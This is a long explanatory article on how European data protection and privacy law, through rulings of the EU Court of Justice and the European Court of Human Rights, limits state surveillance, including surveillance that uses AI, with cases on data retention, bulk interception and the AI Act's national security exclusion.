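# Data protection law as a limit on government use of AI for surveillance

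## How European law restrains state monitoring, and what AI changes

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store, use and share information about identifiable people. In Europe it binds governments as well as companies. Together with the older right to privacy, it is the main tool European judges have used to limit what police and intelligence agencies do with phone records, internet traffic and camera footage. The law still applies when a state uses artificial intelligence (AI) for this work.

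Government computing prompted the first data protection laws. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970, after its authorities had set up data processing centres, and Sweden followed in 1973 amid alarm over a census. France legislated in 1978, after a press report on SAFARI, a government project to link the files that different authorities held on each citizen. The plan to link existing files caused the alarm, and AI now makes such linking much easier.

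### Two courts and five texts

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law for the 27 member states. The General Court, one level below, hears direct challenges to acts of the EU's own institutions. Private people seldom reach the Court of Justice directly. Usually someone sues in a national court, and the judge pauses the case and refers a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds that judge. The charity Privacy International challenged British intelligence agencies this way for obtaining records of everyone's communications from phone and internet companies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, referred its questions in October 2017, and the Court of Justice ruled against the practice in October 2020, according to *Mass surveillance* (2025), a joint factsheet on the case law by the European Court of Human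 Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) applies the European Convention on Human Rights to 46 states, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey. People can apply to it directly after their national courts have rejected their claims, but they must be victims of the violation they allege. This is hard to prove when surveillance is secret, so since 1978 the court has accepted, under certain conditions, that the mere existence of a law permitting such surveillance can make someone a victim. Organisations can apply too. The court's guide to data protection cases (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) cites a 2008 case in which civil liberties groups complained that Britain's Ministry of Defence had intercepted their communications. A religious organisation's application failed in 2013 because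 the data at issue belonged to its members.

Five texts do most of the work in these courts.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it protects or regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 of the Convention | All 46 states | Private and family life, home and correspondence |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter) | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8), access to a court (Article 47) |
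| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies and most public bodies | Most handling of personal data |
| Law Enforcement Directive (2016) | Police and criminal justice bodies, through national laws | Personal data in the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime |
| ePrivacy Directive (2002) | Communications providers, and states that make them depart from its rules | Confidentiality of communications, including records of who contacted whom, when and from where |

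The Convention contains no separate right to data protection, but the Strasbourg judges have derived one from the right to private life. The Charter does contain one, in Article 8 (European Union, 2016). That article requires data to be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on another legal ground. It also entitles people to see and correct the data held on them, and it requires an independent authority to oversee compliance. Where a Charter right matches a Convention right, Article 52(3) gives the two the same meaning but allows EU law to give more protection.

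The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so a lawyer using it to challenge a national surveillance programme must first show that an EU regulation or directive applies to the programme. Governments had relied on the national security exclusion, a clause that puts national security activity outside a law's scope, but Privacy International succeeded because the ePrivacy Directive covers orders to communications providers.

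All of these texts depend on the concept of personal data, which the Strasbourg court defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". The definition covers an internet address that changes with each connection, if somebody can trace it to a subscriber. Solicitors Journal's *Guyvan v Ukraine* describes a November 2025 judgment against Ukraine in which the court treated an employee's phone location and roaming records as personal data, even though they looked merely technical. The law also applies where no sophisticated computing is involved. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the city of Delft over a "force-field analysis" of its Islamic community (*Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2026). Delft was one of ten Dutch municipalities to receive such a fine.

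### The test for limiting a right, in one city centre

A state may limit the rights to privacy and data protection if the measure passes a test set out in Article 52(1) of the Charter, which the Strasbourg court applies in a slightly different form. The measure must have a basis in law and pursue a legitimate aim. It must respect the essence of the right, meaning the core that no public interest can justify taking away. It must also be strictly necessary, going no further than its aim requires, and its benefit must be proportionate to the intrusion.

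From September 2017 the Dutch city of Enschede had a contractor run eleven sensors around the clock in its shopping streets. Each sensor had a range of 20 to 30 metres and recorded the hardware number and signal strength of every phone with its wifi switched on, along with the time to the second. Software replaced the hardware number with a code, and from 2019 also cut off part of the code. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021), counted roughly 1.8 million devices between May 2018 and April 2020. The contractor's side kept six to seven months of records at a time.

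State monitoring that uses personal data needs a legal basis. The GDPR lists six grounds for handling such data, and the regulator found that Enschede had none of them. The European Court of Human Rights also requires a basis in law, and that law must be public and clear. In 2022 the court ruled against Spain over a police file on judges who had signed a manifesto about Catalonia, because no law provided for such a file. When measures are secret, the law need not warn the target, but it must let citizens learn in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may act.

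The essence of the right would probably not have decided the matter. The sensors captured no conversations, and the Court of Justice has kept this test for extreme cases, such as a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications. The aim was also respectable, since Enschede wanted to know whether its investments in the city centre were paying off.

Strict necessity is much harder to satisfy. A beam across the street can count people without identifying them, and it is difficult to see why a headcount needs half a year of movements for each device. Proportionality is also hard to satisfy, since nearly all of the 1.8 million devices must have belonged to people whom nobody suspected of anything. The city tried to filter out residents every night, but the filter missed some. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in a case described in its *Personal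 data protection* factsheet, where police tracked one suspect by GPS for about three months after first trying less intrusive methods.

The regulator fined Enschede €600,000. According to *Dutch city hit with €600,000 GDPR fine over Wi-Fi counters* (Wray, 2021), the regulator accepted that the city had never meant to track anyone and found no sign that anyone had done so. But it held that making tracking possible was itself a serious violation.

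In February 2024 the district court of Overijssel annulled the fine because the regulator had not proved that the data were personal, a question that comes before any of the five steps. According to the law firm BarentsKrans' *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), the court relied on recital 26, an explanatory note in the GDPR's preamble, under which a person counts as identifiable only if somebody could reasonably be expected to use the means of identifying them. The regulator had shown that the contractor's staff could in theory put names to the shortened codes, but not that they were likely to.

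### Snowden and the turn to litigation

Wiretap cases go back decades, but cases about the mass collection of everybody's data multiplied after June 2013. That month Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents describing such collection by the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Campaigners who had suspected these programmes could now describe them in court. Big Brother Watch and other groups applied to the European Court of Human Rights that same year. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. Digital Rights Ireland had begun its case against a law requiring phone companies to store customers' records years before the disclosures, but the judgment came in April 2014.

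*Constitutionalizing Mass Surveillance in the EU* (Celeste and Formici, 2024) explains why so much was left to the courts. Among European constitutions, only Sweden's and Germany's use the word "surveillance", and neither bans mass surveillance, because the drafters of most constitutions could not imagine it being practically possible. Campaigners wanted judges to ban it. The Court of Justice declined, and instead decided case by case which forms of mass surveillance a state may use and on what conditions. According to the study, national parliaments have been slow to write those conditions into law.

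### What AI changes

Collecting data took few resources long before the recent advances in AI. Eleven sensors and a contractor were enough to collect data from 1.8 million phones. Making sense of the records took more because an agency needed people to do it.

In bulk interception, an agency captures communications in large volumes and then filters them. The European Court of Human Rights divided this process into four stages in its 2021 judgment on Big Brother Watch's complaint. First, the agency captures and briefly stores the traffic. Second, it searches the traffic with selectors, which are search terms such as phone numbers. Third, analysts examine the results. Fourth, the agency keeps, uses and perhaps shares the product. The court held that the intrusion deepens with each stage. According to *Bulk Surveillance*, a commentary by the Digital Freedom Fund, which funds digital rights cases,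 analysts at the third stage choose what to read by asking what is "most likely to be of intelligence value". Because they had to choose, most of what an agency captured went unread, which protected people in practice although no statute provided for it.

Language models can now read such material, and agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, can query one database after another and write up what they find. The best-documented change so far concerns video. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025), an essay by an American law professor, describes police networks in Chicago and New York with thousands or tens of thousands of cameras. Officers can search the processed footage for a car or a piece of clothing, and the software automatically flags unusual events, such as a car outside a shop after closing time. A department can therefore monitor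 a large area without paying anyone to watch thousands of hours of recordings. The essay is stronger evidence of what police forces have installed than of how well the systems work. It gives no cost figures, describes the analytics as still in their infancy in May 2025, and reports wrongful arrests after false facial matches.

The best-known statement about using AI to link written records comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the technology. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, he wrote that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported in March 2026. Amodei is well placed to know what the models can do, but he was also arguing his company's side. He described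 a capability and named no agency that has used it in this way. Others whom Axios interviewed did not dispute the capability but disagreed about the rules. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted new ones because AI adds scale to an old worry, while Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the department's existing AI policies were sufficient.

In the Enschede case, the regulator's examples of identification all required somebody's time. A technician might notice that one phone crossed the centre every night between four and five, then stand in the empty street or watch a camera to see who came by. The Overijssel court understandably doubted that anyone would bother. Software that matches camera footage against phone logs could do the same for every passer-by at little extra cost. Recital 26 makes cost, time and available technology part of the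 test, so records that were anonymous for practical purposes in 2019 may be personal data today. If that reading is right, better AI extends the reach of data protection law while making the records more dangerous to the people in them. The court did not have to consider this, because it ruled on what the regulator had proved about 2018 to 2020.

According to the Digital Freedom Fund, agencies have argued that surveillance engages the right to privacy only at its last stage, examination. Settled case law of the European Court of Human Rights is against them, and AI makes it more important that this doesn't change. If an intrusion began only when a person opened a file, an agency could use software to search everyone's data without legally intruding on most of them.

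Staff are also a safeguard because they can refuse an abusive government's orders, document what they see or leak it. Tokson points out that a fully automated system has no such employees. Older surveillance needed people such as Snowden, who leaked details of it. Tokson also warns that near-total monitoring would catch almost everybody in some minor offence, such as speeding or jaywalking, which would let the authorities choose whom to arrest.

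### How a state comes to have AI monitoring

A government can run a surveillance system itself, with its own cameras, sensors or taps on internet cables. Enschede legally did this, even though a contractor installed the sensors. A government can also compel a company to hand over data it already holds, as British agencies did with phone records and American ones do under Section 702, a US foreign intelligence law. Or it can buy the data. Amodei said in his statement that US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Buying data is less of a way around the rules in the EU, because a public body that buys personal data is collecting it and needs a legal basis like any other collector. A government can also buy the AI, or try to take control of it on its own terms, and the dispute is then with the supplier as much as with the people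 being watched.

The following sections first explain which agencies European law applies to, then cover the storage of communications records, bulk interception, machine analysis and police use of biometrics. Later sections cover orders to companies, transfers of data abroad, the purchase or seizure of AI, and what governments do after a court rules against them.

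## When European law applies to intelligence and security agencies

An agency that taps a cable itself and one that orders a phone company to hand over records may end up with the same data, but EU law treats them differently. The difference goes back to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states, including law and order and national security, but adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Law Enforcement Directive regulates how police handle data, but the EU has no such law for intelligence services.

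Governments took that sentence to mean that nothing they did for national security could fall under EU law. The Court of Justice disagreed on 6 October 2020 in two judgments, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*.

### The October 2020 judgments

The British case came from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. According to the tribunal's judgment in *Privacy International v SSFCA and Ors* (2017), the government warned of practical harm and called the standard that EU law would impose on the agencies "impossible and inappropriate". The tribunal itself stressed the serious threat from terrorism and pointed to the attacks in London and Manchester. The French case, *La Quadrature du Net*, is named after a digital rights group that had gone to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) summarised both cases as concerning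 laws that required communications providers to forward users' traffic and location data to a public authority, or to store everyone's.

The dispute over scope turned on two provisions of the ePrivacy Directive. Article 1(3) excludes state activities concerning defence, public security and state security. Article 15(1) lets member states restrict the confidentiality of communications by law to safeguard national security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Governments relied on the exclusion, but the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1) would have no purpose if the laws it describes fell outside the Directive. It added that a law placing duties on providers necessarily involves processing by those providers, which is not an activity of the state. The Court read the GDPR the same way, since it too lets member states restrict people's rights on security grounds. It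 also held that, despite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, a national security aim does not by itself exempt a state from EU law.

Whether EU law applies depends on who handles the data. If the state requires a private provider to store records, pass them on or run software over them, the ePrivacy Directive applies, and so does the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including its test of strict necessity. If an agency does everything with its own staff and equipment, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights constrain it. On this basis, the Court of Justice forbade the bulk hand-over of records to British agencies. Britain had already left the EU, but EU law still applied there until the end of 2020.

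Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, welcome the result but find the reasoning circular. The Court's changes of position support that criticism, and they made the reasoning unlikely to convince governments that had lost on this point. In 2009 the Court upheld the legal basis of an EU law on storing phone records by treating storage as a commercial matter, separate from what police did with the records afterwards. In 2016 it decided that storage and access should be treated together, because companies store the data only so that the authorities can access them. The 2016 judgment described national laws of this kind as concerning activities characteristic of states, but a 2018 judgment held that they could not be regarded as such.

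The rule still covers much surveillance, because private companies own most of the networks and agencies need their help. AI may reduce that need. An agency that already holds large amounts of data can download an open-weight model, which anyone may run on their own machines, and analyse that data without placing a duty on anybody. Under the 2020 judgments, the agency would then be acting alone and the rule would not apply.

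### What counts as national security

EU legislation does not define national security, so the Court defined it in *La Quadrature du Net*. It means protecting the essential functions of the state and "the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures.

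The national security label decides whether EU law applies at all when no provider is involved. If a provider is involved, EU law applies anyway, and the label affects how much the state may do, because the Court allows some measures against the whole population for national security that it forbids for fighting crime. To justify those measures, the threat must be "genuine and present, or at the very least foreseeable". In *SpaceNet*, a 2022 judgment on German phone records, the Court explained that sufficiently concrete circumstances must have arisen, so a government cannot rely on the general state of the world.

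The definition of national security is hard to apply because the Court describes public security, which EU law covers, in much the same terms. Threats to public security include dangers to the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population, foreign relations and military interests. Terrorism falls under both. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that the deciding factor may be time: a threat to national security is present or foreseeable, while public security faces a general and permanent risk. They doubt that anyone can draw this line reliably, especially when police and intelligence services investigate the same plots.

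Since 2015, French law has allowed algorithms to search large sets of communications records for signs of terrorism, and a 2024 law added an experimental algorithm aimed at foreign interference. According to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026), the parliamentary intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". That sounds much like the general and permanent risk that the Court treats as a matter of public security rather than national security. France could reasonably answer that interference by hostile states is inherently a national security matter. But if the threat never ends, it is hard to see how it could justify measures that the Court allows only for a limited period.

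Governments sometimes claim national security in matters far outside its definition. In 2018 the campaign group Civio asked Spain's government for the source code of BOSCO, an algorithm that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused, citing national security, and the Supreme Court did not order disclosure until 2025. Serbia, which is outside the EU, gave the same reason for refusing its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. Neither dispute was about the scope of EU law, and Prabu and Wisniak, who work for a civil society organisation, chose these examples to support an argument. Still, the disputes show that someone needs to check claims of national security. The Court of Justice has long held that a state must substantiate such a claim to escape an EU obligation, but this only helps if someone brings the matter before a judge.

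### The AI Act's exclusion

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a much wider exclusion than the one the Court allowed. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the work, so it covers private contractors as well as the agencies that hire them. It also covers systems that are not sold or deployed in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for these purposes. Excluded systems are not subject to the Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI or its duties to assess effects on fundamental rights.

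The wording dates from the months after the October 2020 judgments. In February 2021 the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, put a similar clause into a draft regulation meant to replace the ePrivacy Directive. That draft never became law, and the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. The Council had already added the clause to its version of the AI Act in late 2022, and a group of states led by France refused to drop it.

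Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exception contradicts the case law of the EU Court of Justice. The Court had distinguished between purely governmental activity and activity that involves private parties, and the AI Act does not make this distinction. Since the Court's reading of the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation, Vogiatzoglou expects that a future ruling could bring the Act into line with the case law.

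The contradiction is less clear than this suggests. In 2020 the Court held that Article 4(2) did not stop a directive from applying to providers, because the directive's text covered them. The AI Act expressly excludes these systems, and EU lawmakers have no obligation under the 2020 judgments to regulate everything they could. To strike the clause down, or read it narrowly, the Court would have to find that the Charter requires regulation here. The critics have a stronger argument against the justification for the exclusion. The Act's preamble bases it on Article 4(2), but the treaty does not require the total exclusion that the governments chose, as the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan points out in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025).

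Lawmakers had reasons besides the treaty to exclude national security from the AI Act. Recital 24 mentions the operational needs of security work and the existence of national rules for it. Some of the Act's duties are hard to reconcile with secrecy, such as documenting how a system works or telling people that they are dealing with one. The Act is also product legislation, written largely with commercial suppliers in mind, and a state might sensibly prefer to govern its intelligence agencies through a dedicated statute with its own oversight body. That argument depends on the quality of the national statute, but the exclusion applies even where a country has none. Danes je nov dan worries that a police force could put a protest under AI surveillance, call it national security and so avoid the Act's stricter rules for law enforcement.

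The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act applies to a system that a supplier sells to both an intelligence service and the police. It also applies when an agency lends its system to police for an ordinary criminal investigation. Most useful AI begins as a commercial product, so Vogiatzoglou expects few companies to find it profitable to build a separate version for national security alone, which would make the exclusion more an assertion of power than a rule with much practical effect.

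The AI Act's national security exclusion covers use "with or without modification", so an agency can take an ordinary commercial system, which its maker has brought into line with the Act for other customers, and use it for surveillance that the Act would forbid to police. The supplier still has its duties for the commercial product, but the agency is exempt from the rules on how the product may be used, which are the ones that matter to people under surveillance.

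The AI Act's national security exclusion leaves data protection law in place, and that law is probably the better basis for challenging surveillance the exclusion covers. The Act does not replace the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, so a government that makes a phone company run AI over its customers' traffic must still comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if the software is exempt from the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that EU data protection law also applies when an agency works on data that a company or the police originally collected.

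### The European Convention and two newer treaties

The European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion. Article 8 lists national security among the aims for which a state may interfere with private life, so an agency that invokes it must still justify the interference. The Strasbourg court often gives governments more latitude on such matters, but it checks whether the case actually concerns national security. In *C.G. and Others v. Bulgaria* (2008), the authorities had expelled a man on national security grounds because of alleged drug dealing, and the court held that the term could not be "stretched beyond its natural meaning".

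Two newer treaties from the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, take opposite approaches to whether they cover intelligence and security agencies. Convention 108+ is the 2018 revision of a 1981 data protection treaty. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI.

| Text | Treatment of national security | Status |
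|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | Covered; a state must justify each interference | In force in all 46 states |
| Convention 108+, Articles 3 and 11 | Covered; states may make exceptions by law if these are necessary and proportionate, and must keep independent and effective review | Needs 38 ratifications; still short of them in early 2025 |
| AI convention, Article 3(2) | A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests | Needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states |
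| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Excluded where the purpose is exclusively national security | In force since August 2024, with duties taking effect in stages |

The 1981 treaty let a state declare that it would not apply the rules to certain kinds of files. The revised treaty, 108+, removes that option, which makes it the only one of these texts to combine detailed data protection rules with full coverage of intelligence work. The AI convention's exemption is broader than the AI Act's because it omits the word "exclusively" and covers any activity "related to" protecting national security interests. It is also stricter, since exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify in a Council of Europe treaty, because the organisation's main human rights convention has no such exemption.

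The EU ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. In June 2026 the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of signatures and ratifications, still listed no date of entry into force for the EU. Once in force, the treaty will add little protection against an intelligence agency whose government uses the national security exemption.

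The Convention therefore applies to an agency that acts alone, whether or not it uses AI. It is a slower remedy than EU law because claimants must first go through the national courts and, if they then win in Strasbourg, the government largely chooses how to comply. Under EU law, a national judge who gets an answer from the Court of Justice must set aside any national statute that conflicts with it.

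### A proposal to ask who is being watched

Governments want the scope of EU law to depend on a measure's purpose, while the Court makes it depend on whether a company is involved. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou propose a different test, under which EU law would apply to any national security measure that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU or processes their personal data. They borrow the idea from Article 3(2) of the GDPR, which already covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. They support the proposal with two examples of products that governments buy from private firms.

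Police in the German state of Hesse used data analysis software from the American company Palantir to connect people, groups, places and objects across three police databases, and also fed it traffic data from telecoms companies. The software could generate new suspicions as well as help with existing ones. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the powers under which Hesse used it and similar powers in Hamburg. The Law Enforcement Directive covered the case because the police were the users. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou ask what would happen if an intelligence service ran the same kind of software. The company would only be supplying a tool, and nobody would have imposed a duty on a communications provider, so a narrow reading of the 2020 judgments would put the analysis outside EU law.

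The legal scholar Douwe Korff reads the judgments more broadly. He argues that intelligence services fall under EU law because they constantly exchange data with police and others who are subject to it. Vogiatzoglou's own article on the AI Act treats a similar view as settled, while the joint article calls it debatable. The more cautious view seems right. If EU law applied whenever data had once passed through a company's hands, it would cover almost everything an agency holds, and the Court deliberately left some of that outside.

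The other product is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner touching anything. Its operator can then get the stored photos, encrypted messages and calls, and switch on the microphone and camera. According to a European Parliament committee of inquiry, the governments of Poland, Hungary and Spain used Pegasus, and Greece used a rival product called Predator. The EU's data protection supervisor has warned that Pegasus threatens the essence of the right to privacy. On the narrow reading, EU law does not apply here either, because no communications provider has to do anything. The best argument for the proposal is that, on this reading, an order to a phone company for call records gets full review under the Charter, while the seizure of everything on a phone gets none.

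The Parliament's committee tried to close the gap by pointing to the ePrivacy Directive, which also protects users' devices. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou find this confusing and ask what such a right would contain. Its content is set out in the Directive, under which nobody may store information on a user's device, or read what is there, without consent, subject to narrow exceptions. The harder problem is that the Directive excludes the state's own security activities, and an agency's own installation of spyware looks like a clear example.

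One objection to the proposal is that it contradicts Article 4(2). Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou reply that member states would remain free to define their security interests and choose their measures, and would only have to accept review, as they already do for phone records. They add that the proposal would address a complaint from American commentators. The Court of Justice examines American surveillance when it decides whether Europeans' data may go to the United States, but, they say, holds European agencies to a lower standard. Member states would also no longer be tempted to call a measure national security to escape review. Still, almost every surveillance measure processes somebody's personal data, so the proposal would leave very little under member states' "sole responsibility". The comparison with Article 3(2) is also limited, because that provision extends EU law to more companies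 within a field the EU already regulates.

They regard the lack of a legal basis as the more serious objection and do not claim to have an easy answer. They would prefer lawmakers to amend the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, but admit that this is unrealistic while the Council wants the opposite. Failing that, they would have the Court rely directly on the right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter and on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU its power to legislate on the subject. But Article 8, like the rest of the Charter, applies only to the implementation of EU law, and Article 16 covers only activities within the scope of EU law, so neither can easily establish that a measure is within that scope. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Eleni Kosta infers that the Charter does not apply to national security because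 the Court did not mention the Charter when it discussed scope, while Hielke Hijmans thinks that EU standards on fundamental rights could in principle bind the agencies.

Article 4(2) leaves member states free to bind their own agencies without waiting for the Court. Danes je nov dan, writing for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has asked Slovenia to define narrowly in law when AI may be used for national security, and to keep a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those of the security services. A government could adopt the definition without revealing any secrets. The register would meet more resistance and would probably need a confidential section that only the oversight body can read.

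## Limits on collecting and storing everyone's communications records

Under the ePrivacy Directive, phone and internet companies must erase or anonymize traffic data, such as records of who called whom, once they no longer need them to carry the communication or bill for it. Investigators often want records that are months old, so many governments have passed data retention laws, which require companies to store the records of all their customers in case the authorities ask for them. EU law covers these laws because they bind private providers, and since 2014 the Court of Justice has been deciding which of them the Charter allows.

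### What the records reveal

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), for example, the Court examined a German law that required companies to store data about phone calls, but not what people said. The data included the numbers of both parties, the call's start and end times, the identifiers of their phones and SIM cards, and the mobile mast each phone was using when the call began.

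The Court nevertheless treats such records as no less sensitive than the conversations themselves. In its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, which Statewatch's *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18* (2020) reproduces, the Court reasoned that the records together show where people live, where they go, what they do every day and whom they know. An investigator can use them to infer someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The German parliament seems to have accepted a small part of this argument, since it exempted calls to registered helplines for people in psychological or social distress, which makes sense only if the mere fact of a call can expose something private.

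In the Court's view, the intrusion begins when the company stores the records, whether or not an official ever looks at them. People who know that their contacts are on file may communicate less freely, and the Court was especially concerned about whistleblowers and people bound by professional secrecy. Storing so many records also creates a risk of abuse and unlawful access. Access by the authorities is a separate intrusion that needs its own justification.

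### The rulings from 2014 to 2022

The first data retention law that the EU's Court of Justice struck down was the EU's own. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required member states to make communications companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years. Courts in Ireland and Austria asked the Court of Justice whether the Directive was valid, the Irish one in a case brought by Digital Rights Ireland, and on 8 April 2014 the Court ruled that it was not. In its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the Court called the interference with fundamental rights "particularly serious" and found that the Directive did not limit it to what was strictly necessary. The Directive covered practically the whole population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime, and did not confine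 storage to a period, an area or a group of people connected with such crime.

Some countries still had data retention laws after the Court struck down the Directive. The day after the judgment, the telecoms company Tele2 told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing the data and erase what it had, although Swedish law still required it to keep all traffic and location data. In Britain, Tom Watson, a member of parliament, and two others challenged an act that let a minister order companies to retain data. The Court joined the two cases and decided them in December 2016. It held in *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016) that EU law rules out general and indiscriminate retention, meaning the storage of everyone's data without any link between the person and a threat or crime. A law requiring this makes storage the rule, when the ePrivacy Directive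 allows it only as an exception to confidentiality. The Court allowed only targeted retention to fight serious crime, and it required a court or an independent authority to approve access in advance.

Governments then defended retention on national security grounds. When *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about French and Belgian laws, came before the Court, it had not yet ruled on whether national security could justify retention under the ePrivacy Directive. In October 2020 it accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. To reconcile this with its own rule that objective criteria must connect the stored data with the aim, the Court held that the existence of the threat is itself enough to establish the connection, even for people who have nothing to do with the threat.

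The Court of Justice kept the ban on storing everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight the most serious crime. The Belgian constitutional court had raised the state's duty to protect children and other vulnerable people from violence and abuse. The Court of Justice agreed that such duties exist, but held that they cannot justify such a serious intrusion on practically an entire population. It made several smaller concessions to investigators for IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), subscribers' names and data that companies already hold.

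*Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned access to communications records. An Estonian court had convicted a defendant of thefts, using another person's bank card and violence against people involved in court proceedings, based partly on phone records that police had obtained with the approval of the prosecutor's office. The Court of Justice held that only serious crime or a serious threat to public security can justify access to traffic or location data that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, even if the request covers only a short period. It also held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later argue the case is not independent enough to approve access.

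Germany tried to write a milder data retention law. Companies had to keep call and connection data for ten weeks and location data for four, but could not keep email data or a list of websites visited. They also had to encrypt the data, store them on isolated systems, have two authorised people present for any access, and log every access. The law had been on hold since 2017, according to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked whether these differences were enough to make it lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the Court of Justice held that they were not, because even the smaller set of data could allow precise conclusions about people's lives. As the law firm Wiggin explains in its summary, strict conditions on access cannot justify the storage, because storage and access are separate interferences with people's rights.

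### The 2024 ruling on France's anti-piracy agency

In France, an agency called Hadopi (since merged into the media regulator Arcom) warned people who shared copyrighted files online. Rights holders' organisations collected the IP addresses from which users uploaded films or music, and the agency asked internet providers for the names linked to those addresses. Robinson (2025), a criminal law scholar at Leiden, explains in the commentary *A ‘necessary and limited development’ of the data retention case law* that a first infringement brought a warning, a repeat within a year brought a sterner one, and a third could go to the public prosecutor.

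This system did not fit the 2020 judgment, which allowed companies to store everyone's source IP addresses only to fight serious crime. A source IP address identifies the person making a connection but not whom that person contacts. The judgment set this limit because a series of IP addresses can reveal a person's entire activity online. Sharing a film usually doesn't count as serious crime. La Quadrature du Net and three other groups challenged the French rules, and the case (C-470/21) went to the Full Court of all 27 judges, which sits only for matters of exceptional importance.

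In April 2024 the judges let the system stand on conditions, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights sets out in *CJEU C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024). Providers must store the data in a way that prevents anyone from being profiled, for instance by keeping identity data, IP addresses and other traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation. Officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder and may not track what that person does online. If someone keeps infringing copyright, a court or independent body must review the case before officials link the person's name to the titles of the shared files, since a list of titles can reveal a good deal about a person. That review may never be fully automated, even though there can be millions of online copyright infringements. An independent third party must also regularly inspect the copyright agency's data processing system.

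The Court reasoned that an IP address works much like a name and address if officials can use it only to identify someone. States may already require companies to store names and addresses to fight any crime. Robinson calls this reasoning a kind of legal fiction. He also notes that the Court never made clear whether it is the provider or the investigators who must be unable to draw precise conclusions from the separated data.

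La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), a comment by the claimant, calls the ruling "a major U-turn" and concludes that Europe's police forces have won. The group lost the case, but it has a point, because storing everyone's IP addresses no longer counts as a serious interference in every case, and the new rule reaches far beyond copyright. The Court applied its reasoning to other offences that people commit online or that the internet makes easier to commit or prepare, and Robinson finds this wording strikingly open-ended. EDRi, in *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, doubts that providers currently separate the data as the Court requires. It also fears that states which already allow access to IP addresses for any offence will take the ruling as vindication and ignore its conditions.

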